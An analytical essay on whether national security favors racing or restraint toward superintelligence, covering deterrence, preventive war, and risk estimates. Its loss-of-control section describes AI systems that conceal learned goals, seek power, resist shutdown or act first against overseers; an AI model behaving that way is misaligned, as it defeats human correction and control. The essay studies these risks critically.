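# National Security Arguments for Slowing Superintelligence, and Why Their Conclusion Is Fragile

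## The case for racing and the argument that turns it around

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research and military planning. No one has built it yet. Since 2024, strategists in the United States have disagreed about whether their country should race to build it before China does. Those who oppose racing favor restraint, meaning that a state deliberately slows, pauses or forgoes developing superintelligence. Advocates of restraint often appeal to the interests of humanity as a whole, but a few make a narrower case that a defense ministry could accept. They argue that even a government that cares only about its own security should want superintelligence to come more slowly, because a race could end in war, loss of control over the AI, or tyranny at home.

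The security argument concerns superintelligence only in the researchers' sense. Many authors call this ASI, for artificial superintelligence, and use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for systems roughly on a par with people. But on September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or SI where they had written AI. Under the order, SI covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, so a federal document about SI may concern an ordinary chatbot. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies still wrote AI.

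### Deterrence and the security dilemma

Both camps reason from two older ideas in the study of war, one of which is nuclear deterrence. A state has a nuclear deterrent when it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, which makes attacking it unattractive even for a stronger enemy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the clearest statement of the security case for restraint, uses the example of an all-out war between the United States and China. The United States might well win, but would not accept the destruction of a major American city in order to do so.

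Deterrence of this kind depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, which is why nuclear powers put missiles on hard-to-find submarines and road-mobile launchers. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union promised in a joint statement to give priority to "highly survivable systems", so that neither side would have a reason to strike first.

The other idea is the security dilemma, which arises when the measures one state takes for its own defense make another state less safe. Suppose a country builds interceptors only to protect its cities from missiles. Its rival now has a weaker deterrent, since fewer of its missiles would get through, so it builds more of them or begins to think about using them early. Both countries end up less secure, though neither wished the other harm. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave a classic account of the problem in 1978. Superintelligence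 fits it rather well, since a program that Washington regards as insurance can look to Beijing like preparation for disarming China.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His central claim is that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that the holder could defeat or disarm any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. He argues that a state with superintelligence could set billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, to work day and night on weapons, and so make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

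Aschenbrenner illustrates the value of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was roughly equal in numbers but had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. It destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI systems start to speed up their own improvement, which he and others call an intelligence explosion.

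Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy does not by itself apply to China or Russia. Aschenbrenner therefore forecasts that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could slip in and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The case for racing depends on something like this being true. If the losing state's nuclear forces survive, it can still deter the winner, and coming second is a setback it can live with.

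The other half of the case is that China could build superintelligence first. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories were well ahead but could easily lose their lead. China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could make chips that were good enough, if more expensive to use. It could also steal the algorithms it lacked, because the American laboratories guarded them poorly. He does not expect a Chinese victory to be reversible, because a dictator with an obedient robotic army and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt.

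Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful" because of the risk of breakout, a sudden dash by one party to build what the treaty forbids. In the 1980s the superpowers cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. An agreement on superintelligence would be more like disarmament to zero, where a single hidden crash program could upset the balance of power. He wants the United States to secure a clear lead first, which would also give it time for safety work. Only then would it offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against proliferation.

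Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report to it on the security side of economic relations with China, endorsed racing. All 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024). The first of the report's 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI. It also recommends multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX Rating" for AI goods. The newsletter Hyperdimensional explains that this rating would put the government first in line for chips, computing capacity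 and whatever else the project needed, but would not allow it to seize private assets.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security ReviewOmmission gives less support for its position than Aschenbrenner does for his. Its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argues that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will shift the balance of power in its favor, but does not show that AGI is such a technology. Hyperdimensional complained that the report, at nearly 800 pages, did not justify its boldest proposal. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI". Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, looked for evidence of this in the Commission's report and found none, only China's long-stated wish to lead the world in AI, which is different from racing towards AGI.

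Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, defended it a few months later in an interview with Axios (2025). Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he granted that there were "definitely risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government have the capability than the Chinese government. He also said that the United States should expect surprises about how advanced China is, and should not wait for its intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead. He thus argues for racing partly because the United States cannot be sure how far China has got and so should assume the worst.

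Official enthusiasm has since taken other forms. In November 2025 the Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a new agency for export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In the order creating the Genesis Mission, Trump said the United States was in a decisive race over AI, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*, but the program applies AI to scientific discovery and is not a superintelligence project.

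### An internal critique

Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford, published their reply in December 2024. They start from their opponents' assumptions, which they don't defend, and try to show that these assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion.

Katzke and Futerman adopt two assumptions from the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the state that develops it first. For this to hold, they argue, the gain in military power must be sudden, since gradual gains would give other states time to keep pace or interfere. It must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrents. They therefore focus mostly on superintelligence rather than AGI. A state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, much as states benefited from industrialization, and then being first to develop it would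 matter much less.

The second assumption is that states are rational and well informed and put their own survival first. International relations scholars call this outlook defensive realism. It fits the racers' argument, since they say America must race to avoid being at an adversary's mercy and do not usually speak of conquest.

In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the paper, Katzke and Futerman write that "the same assumptions that favor a race also make it self-defeating". If superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, every nuclear power has a strong reason to stop its rival from getting it. If it can overwhelm any army, losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the state that built it. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's courts, legislature and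 army. Katzke and Futerman describe these as three barriers that a state would have to pass one after another to win.

The method lets Katzke and Futerman make their case without settling how powerful superintelligence will be or taking a position on how likely a loss of control is. However, their conclusion holds only for those who accept the assumptions. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, has little reason to race for superintelligence, but the argument gives them no reason for restraint either. Katzke and Futerman also do not argue against ordinary technological competition. In their view, the United States could keep seeking a general lead in technology without a project aimed at superintelligence.

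### The argument in five premises

Katzke and Futerman do not number their steps, but the argument comes apart fairly naturally into five premises:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage.
2. Rival states know this.
3. A race to superintelligence therefore brings grave dangers to the state that races: war, loss of control, and concentrated power at home.
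4. Mutual restraint is better for each state than a race.
5. Each state can be sufficiently sure that the other complies.

The conclusion is that each state should hold back as long as the other does.

Advocates of racing supply two of the argument's premises, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that rivals know this. Katzke and Futerman disagree with them by claiming that the race carries grave dangers. That claim alone is not enough to justify stopping, because a government may accept a dangerous race if the alternative is worse, just as people accept dangerous operations when the disease is worse. The argument therefore also has to compare a world in which both states race with one in which both hold back.

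That comparison leaves a gap, because two states may both prefer mutual restraint to a race while each would most like to race alone. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and races only if the other races. They therefore need a strong form of the fourth premise, namely that a state would not want to race if it trusted its rival to hold back.

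The last premise concerns trust, and the word "sufficiently" matters because Katzke and Futerman do not require certainty. They argue that the worse a race would be, the more doubt about the other side a state can tolerate. Still, a state needs some way to verify that the other is keeping the agreement. Whether it has one depends on facts about data centers, chips and spies that strategic reasoning cannot establish. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout and Kuiken's about surprise both bear on this premise, which draws more doubt than any of the others.

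### What kind of restraint

A government persuaded by all this would still have to choose a form of restraint. It could slow down unilaterally. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something similar, a US ban on developing superintelligence with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. Even Aschenbrenner allows that the United States might have to pause for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safe. But the five premises don't directly support unilateral slowing, because the argument compares both states holding back with both racing.

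Two states could also agree on a mutual slowdown, in which both continue at a lower pace or under shared safety conditions, or on a moratorium, the strictest form of mutual restraint, which halts superintelligence development. Katzke and Futerman are not entirely consistent between the two. They say at one point that states should prefer "slow and cooperative development", but the treaty they go on to discuss is an agreement not to pursue superintelligence at all. The difference affects what each side has to check, because any superintelligence project violates a moratorium, while a slowdown requires each state to judge how far a permitted project has advanced.

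Finally, a state may hold back because it fears how its rivals would respond if it didn't. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, relies on this fear. Such restraint needs no treaty and little trust, but the threat must be believable.

### What makes the conclusion fragile

The conclusion is fragile because a modest change in one estimate can reverse it. Suppose a government works out that it should hold back if it is at least 80% sure that its rival is doing the same. It is 85% sure, so it holds back. Then a satellite photographs a large data center that no one can explain, and the government's confidence drops to 75%. It should now race, even though its values and reasoning are unchanged and no premise about war or loss of control has proved false.

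A fragile argument may thus still be a good one. Its fragility is a practical problem because an agreement has to last for years, through changes of government and much contradictory intelligence. The conclusion can also change back, so a government that races at 75% should be willing to stop if better evidence brings it back to 85%. Much of the argument is fragile in this way because it depends on how grave the dangers are, how much better mutual restraint would be and how much certainty is enough. These are all matters of degree, and governments have to estimate them for a technology that does not exist yet.

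## How a race could provoke the war it is meant to win

Of all the dangers in a race, war could come earliest, because a frightened rival might attack before anyone had finished building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman start from a common pattern in arms races, in which a state that cannot match its rival's new weapons tries to stop the rival from completing them. This is a preventive attack, an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Israel carried one out in 1981, when its aircraft bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. (Writers on AI often say "preemptive" instead, though strictly that word refers to striking an enemy who is about to strike first.)

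### From a crash program to an attack

If the United States began a crash program to build superintelligence, and Chinese leaders came to believe that the resulting system could find their nuclear missiles or shoot them down, they would expect to lose their deterrent, perhaps for good. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists put great weight on mutual vulnerability, in which each side can still hurt the other. American rhetoric does little to reassure them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's dominance at the end of the Cold War.

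The Chinese government would then have to weigh being disarmed against the consequences of attacking. An all-out nuclear attack on the United States would be no better than being disarmed, because the retaliation would be ruinous. A smaller attack might avoid such retaliation. China could try to cripple the project with a cyberattack, or fire conventional missiles at data centers and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman even mention tactical nuclear weapons, since Russian military planners have discussed limited nuclear strikes. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first does not cover cyberattacks or conventional strikes. These may be the more dangerous options, because a government that expects only limited retaliation is more likely to take the risk.

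The attack would have to come before the project was finished. If China could still deter the United States afterwards, the American advantage would not have been decisive.

### Spying or attack

A rival that cannot build an advanced model could also steal one. The most valuable target would be the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could keep the weights safe for long, since even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They conclude that an American project faces a dilemma. If spying works, China keeps pace and the United States loses the lead that justified the race. If spying fails, China has no way to catch up and is more tempted to attack.

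The dilemma is slightly too simple, because spying can partly succeed. Agents might learn that a project is months from success without getting anything that would help China copy it. China would then know that it was losing and roughly how much time it had left, which is probably the worst case for peace. Protection against spies also conflicts with protection against missiles. To guard the weights, a government would want a few isolated sites and closely watched staff, but Katzke and Futerman point out that such a concentrated project is easier to destroy in a single strike.

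They think a race could avoid a serious risk of war under only three conditions:

1. The nuclear-armed rivals have not grasped what superintelligence would mean.
2. The United States can hide how far it has got.
3. China thinks its own chance of winning is good enough that it need not risk an attack.

They reject the first because a China that did not recognize the importance of superintelligence would not be racing, so the United States would have nothing to fear from it. They think secrecy is unlikely because a project of this size would show in its energy use, its supply chains and its researchers' movements. The third condition requires a race so close that nobody has the spare months for safety work that advocates of racing hope to gain from a lead.

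*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports Katzke and Futerman on secrecy. It predicts that China will follow American projects closely and that American security will be too weak to prevent this. But it also gives a reason to doubt them on awareness, because influential people in China are more often skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. An American government that fears China will become convinced later could therefore try to build superintelligence before that happens. Katzke and Futerman's answer doesn't fully address that motive, although a visible crash program would give the skeptics in Beijing good evidence that they were wrong.

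Their list also leaves out a fourth condition, that China sees the danger clearly but judges that an attack would fail or would not be worth the consequences. Most of the later debate concerns this possibility.

### What players do in a simulated race

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game called Intelligence Rising as evidence that the losing side would use force. Teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet and Baidu, that compete to develop what the game calls radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. For the paper, an independent expert asked the game's three senior facilitators what tended to happen.

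The facilitators recalled that players often split into national blocs, and that the losing bloc then used military action to keep the winner from deploying its AI. Players stole model weights or algorithms in most games. They sometimes agreed to slow down, but found it hard to trust one another and often cheated. The facilitators came away more worried about direct military conflict, and convinced that rivals need assurances of each other's autonomy before transformative AI arrives.

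This is fairly weak evidence about real governments. It consists of the impressions of three people who helped to run the game, and one of the game's purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The game assumes that AI progress continues at the current pace or faster, which is much of what skeptics dispute. Players also risk nothing when they order a missile strike. The facilitators report that several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which fits poorly with the idea that the first to finish takes everything.

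The games may be better evidence of how people reason once they accept that idea. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes similar results from exercises that the research organization RAND held on how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

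### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on superintelligence being able to neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks it could not. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon writes about AGI but uses the term broadly enough to include superintelligence.

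He argues that a state could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all the enemy's weapons in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that no one could rehearse in full, so even a very capable AI would struggle to estimate the odds of success.

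Destroying all of an enemy's launchers is hard. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and its enemy has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, the enemy has only about a 37% chance of destroying all 100. Even at 99.9% each, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one survives, and one may be enough to destroy a city.

The failures might not be independent, because a cyberattack on the network that carries launch orders could disable every launcher at once. Fearon answers that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed code tables. Even a successful cyberattack would disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons.

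A nearly perfect defense looks even harder to Fearon. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel among decoys. He suggests that a nuclear state could also smuggle in small bombs, the way traffickers bring in huge quantities of drugs. Russia seems to have responded to American missile defenses partly by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, countries could move them to large inland lakes, where enemy ships cannot follow.

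Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He infers that even explosive economic growth from AI would not allow one nuclear state to conquer another. Alex Weisiger (2025), also a political scientist, reaches much the same view in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. He writes that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them and launching them is easier than stopping them. He adds that even a country with a nuclear monopoly might not get its way in everyday disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against enemies without nuclear weapons.

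One reply to Fearon is that he assumes the defender has time to adapt. In Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an attacker with a lead in AI can answer each countermeasure faster than the defender can invent new ones. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead could break out of mutual deterrence in two to five years. This is a serious objection, because a country cannot quickly build new submarines or move old ones. However, Fearon's point about delay also applies to the attacker, which must build factories and sensors and train crews before it can use its AI's designs. A breakout of two to five years is also much slower than the sudden leap that Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires. It would give China years to strengthen its deterrent, or to attack.

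A more basic objection is that people may be unable to judge what superintelligence could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon admits he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash the enemy's leaders, though he doubts that discussing unlimited powers helps anyone make policy. If the gorilla comparison is right, it also counts against confident forecasts that superintelligence *would* disarm a nuclear power. Fearon has the stronger case when engineers understand the weapons and postures involved, especially if the rival has a few years to respond. His case is weakest if an intelligence explosion outruns every response, which is the scenario advocates of racing have in mind.

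### Would one nuclear power attack another?

Even a mistaken belief in decisive advantage could start a war. Fearon gave the standard explanation in 1995, long before he wrote about AI. He argued that rational states usually do better to bargain than to fight, because war damages both sides, but that bargaining can break down when one side is about to become much stronger. The rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to superintelligence and concludes that the problem creates a significant risk of war before either state develops it. Delaney and Fearon can both be right about the theory, but they disagree about whether the shift in power would be large enough to make bargaining break down.

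Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have studied the question most directly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) work through three scenarios and find the probability of war low in absolute terms. They kept that finding in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, that in this version the risk depends on four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, above all if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last.

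A made-up example shows how these variables interact. Suppose China values its present security at 100 points and would have none left if an American superintelligence were decisive enough to disarm it. It believes that an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project, and that it would lose 30 points on average from retaliation and escalation. If China is certain that superintelligence would be decisive, attacking saves it 50 points on average and loses it 30, so it attacks. If it sees only a 50% chance that superintelligence would be decisive, and expects no loss otherwise, attacking saves 25 points and China holds back. It attacks only if it puts that chance above 60%. But if the United States spreads out and hardens its data centers until an attack has only a 25% chance of success, China should hold back even if it is certain that superintelligence would be decisive.

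This last case matters for policy because it reduces the danger of war without requiring a slowdown. The RAND paper recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers for this reason. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favors a more resilient AI industry and defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and presents them as an alternative both to winning the race and to restricting progress. These measures cost money and may delay a project somewhat, but a government worried only about a preventive attack might well prefer them to a treaty.

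Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do, while a state that is behind must act on a forecast. This finding reverses Katzke and Futerman's scenario, because the attacker would be the state that is ahead. Finishing first would therefore not end the danger. An American government could reasonably reply that it need not fear a war that only it would start, but it would still have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting its lead disappear.

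Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they give further reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a program, and missile strikes on data centers would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept what it feared would be a shift in the balance of power. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also expect a race to add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and already divides the two powers.

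China might have a simpler reason not to attack. In the same collection as Fearon, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack would then only interrupt research that China hoped to steal. This strategy makes sense only if Chinese leaders believe they can survive coming second, which means they do not accept the premise that reaching AGI first gives a country a decisive advantage.

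### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, disputes that slower development would make war less likely. She argues that states blunder into conflict mainly because they are unsure what their rivals can do and intend. She therefore considers the uncertain period before AGI arrives the most dangerous, and thinks that the longer it lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal mistake. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI exists, she expects it to help governments foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, for example.

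Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, takes the opposite view in the next chapter. He thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors under pressure cut corners. He observes that AI companies used to hold back some new models for many months, whereas by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thought, but in AI the balance could change within weeks. A leader who thought a rival was about to neutralize their country's nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to one another faster than people can step in.

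Much of the disagreement depends on how open development would be. Kreps wants it to be fast and visible, with governments able to follow each other's test results and use of computing power. She concedes that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival does not. In a race, each side has strong reasons to hide its progress, so development is likely to be fast without the openness her argument depends on.

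Better information calms rivals when neither is about to gain a decisive advantage. But if one is, the other learns from that information that it is losing and must act soon, which is when Rendall and colleagues think an attack is most likely. Kreps's argument therefore works best for the kind of AGI she describes, a tool for prediction and planning, and much less well for a superintelligence that could disarm a nuclear power.

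### When the advantage is less than decisive

Katzke and Futerman tie the danger of war to the motive for racing. If Fearon is right that no AI can cancel a well-designed nuclear deterrent, China has little reason to bomb American data centers, and the United States can accept coming second. A government that agrees with him has less to fear from a race and less to gain from winning it. Some danger of war would remain because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, so in a crisis both sides might wrongly expect to win.

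However, as a decisive advantage looks less likely, the fear of war may fade faster than the motive to race. Fearon accepts that AI could bring real gains in conventional war and might, for example, help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state would have good reason to compete for an advantage of that size, but hardly enough reason to risk a nuclear crisis to keep a rival from gaining it. In the example above, China holds back whenever it puts the chance of a decisive advantage below 60%. An American government that put the chance at 40% would still badly want to be first. In that range, the threat of preventive attack gives it little reason for restraint, and the case for slowing down must rest on other dangers.

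The two governments may also disagree about what superintelligence can do. American leaders will decide whether to race based on their own beliefs, but the risk of a preventive attack depends on what Chinese leaders believe. If Washington is convinced of superintelligence's power and Beijing is skeptical, a race will look both valuable and fairly safe to Washington, at least until Beijing changes its mind. American officials could themselves convince Beijing by describing superintelligence as a decisive weapon to win support for building it.

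## How loss of control and concentrated power threaten the state that wins

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States would be in danger even if it built superintelligence first and China never attacked. The danger would come from the system itself and from the few people who command it. Loss of control means that people can no longer constrain or correct an AI system that acts against their intentions.

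### Why a selfish state should fear its own system

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could defeat the forces of any great power, including the United States. As Katzke and Futerman argue, a system that could disarm China could presumably also disarm its maker if it escaped control.

This inference is slightly hasty, because the advantage might come from weapons that the system designs and people operate. A government could then try to keep the system away from the weapons. But Katzke and Futerman think much of a superintelligence's military value lies in its ability to act on its own, and Aschenbrenner's examples of drone swarms and robot factories suggest the same. A country that kept people in charge of every step would lose much of the speed its lead depends on.

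Rendall and colleagues explain that people could lose control of an AI system because its good conduct in training does not reveal which goal it has learned. Developers reward the behavior they want, but many different goals can produce that behavior, so the system may act quite differently once it is in use. Even a system that is not hostile may seek power and resources and resist being switched off, since doing so helps it achieve almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues also see a security dilemma, in which people who fear that a system is gaining the upper hand have a reason to shut it down early, and a system that expects this has a reason to act first. They grant that a superintelligence's goals might not conflict with human ones.

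The speed of progress makes failure more likely. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap to a system that outclasses other countries' best AI as well as their armies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, describes how such a leap might happen. Developers build an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then run 10,000 copies. Even if this speeds up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development fits into a year. Developers who used to have a year to make each new generation safe would have about five weeks. They also could not rehearse the later stages without risking the disaster they want to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the default result of a full-speed attempt.

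A race adds to the problem because it tempts each side to move researchers and computing power from safety to capability. Aschenbrenner would use part of an American lead to work on safety, but that requires a large lead and a government willing to give some of it up while a rival is catching up. The automated researchers could also work on safety, but their developers would have to rely on that work before they knew whether they could trust the researchers.

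### Why a rational government might build anyway

The political scientist Nathan Sears, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, argued that a threat to humanity's existence also threatens every nation's survival, since there can be no states without people. Realists hold that states put their survival first, and Sears saw a flaw in this view because states often fail to remove such threats. Katzke and Futerman agree that these threats endanger every state, but they reject his criticism of realism because a state may leave one in place if removing it would expose the state to a threat it thinks more likely.

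They illustrate this with an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence. American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If the United States holds back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it instead. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage. The officials consider these two outcomes equally bad, because a realist state regards being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. Holding back therefore carries twice the risk of disaster, so the United States builds.

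Katzke and Futerman do not vary these numbers. The three variations below are additions to their example, and each of them reverses the choice.

Suppose an agreement cuts the chance that China builds superintelligence from 20% to 5%. Holding back now carries a 5% chance of disaster and building still carries 10%, so the United States should hold back. Even an imperfect agreement is enough if it brings the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below the chance that the United States would lose control of its own.

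Now suppose American engineers persuade the officials that the risk from their own project is 2%. The same agreement still leaves a 5% chance that China builds, so it no longer suffices and the United States should build. The conclusion changes even though China has done nothing new and the inspectors are no less effective. The engineers may be right, but people who run a project tend to believe in it, and the officials would have few independent ways to check the figure.

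The third variation needs no agreement, but it drops the assumption that loss of control and Chinese dominance are equally bad. Count Chinese dominance as 100 points of harm and loss of control as 300, and suppose that China's project also has a 10% chance of escaping control. If the United States builds, the expected harm is 10% of 300, or 30 points. If it holds back and China builds, the expected harm is 10% of 300 plus 90% of 100, or 120 points. At the original odds, China builds only one time in five, so the expected harm of holding back is 24 points, less than the 30 from building. Holding back is the better choice if officials think loss of control is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance.

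This result depends on how likely American officials think a Chinese project is to escape control. If they put the chance at 30%, loss of control must be more than 3.5 times as bad as Chinese dominance before restraint is the better choice. At 50%, restraint is never better, because it leaves the United States with the same risk of a runaway system as building does, plus the risk of Chinese dominance. An official who thinks China is reckless can therefore fear loss of control intensely and still want to race.

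### "Better dead than Red"

Sears's observation gives a reason to think loss of control is worse than foreign dominance. The people of a dominated country may one day recover their independence, which is impossible if they are extinct. But governments have not always reasoned this way. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

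Katzke and Futerman contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. When Robert Oppenheimer asked what risk was acceptable, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit at three in a million. The scientists calculated that the real risk was lower, and the test went ahead. Germany had already surrendered by then, so nobody had to weigh that risk against a Nazi bomb. Compton said even slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending humanity, but Katzke and Futerman call this an extreme position and do not rely on it.

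Hendrycks and colleagues add that if several powers take such gambles, they are playing global Russian roulette. If two independent projects each had a 10% risk of escaping control, the chance that at least one escaped would be 19%. This calculation is in tension with the premise of decisive advantage, because a first mover that kept control could stop the second project. Combining the risks is more plausible if the projects run side by side or if the winner's advantage is less than decisive.

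### What experts think the risk is

Experts do not agree on an estimate that officials could use in place of the made-up 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Asked what would follow if machines came to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

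The wording of the question affected the answers. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance of the same outcome arising from people's inability to control AI. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* calls the finding of at least 5% robust because four versions of the question gave similar answers. That is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously. It is less helpful to a government offered the agreement described above, because the government would accept at 10% and be indifferent at 5%.

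Other groups give very different numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from below 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Some people use "catastrophe" to mean extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human power.

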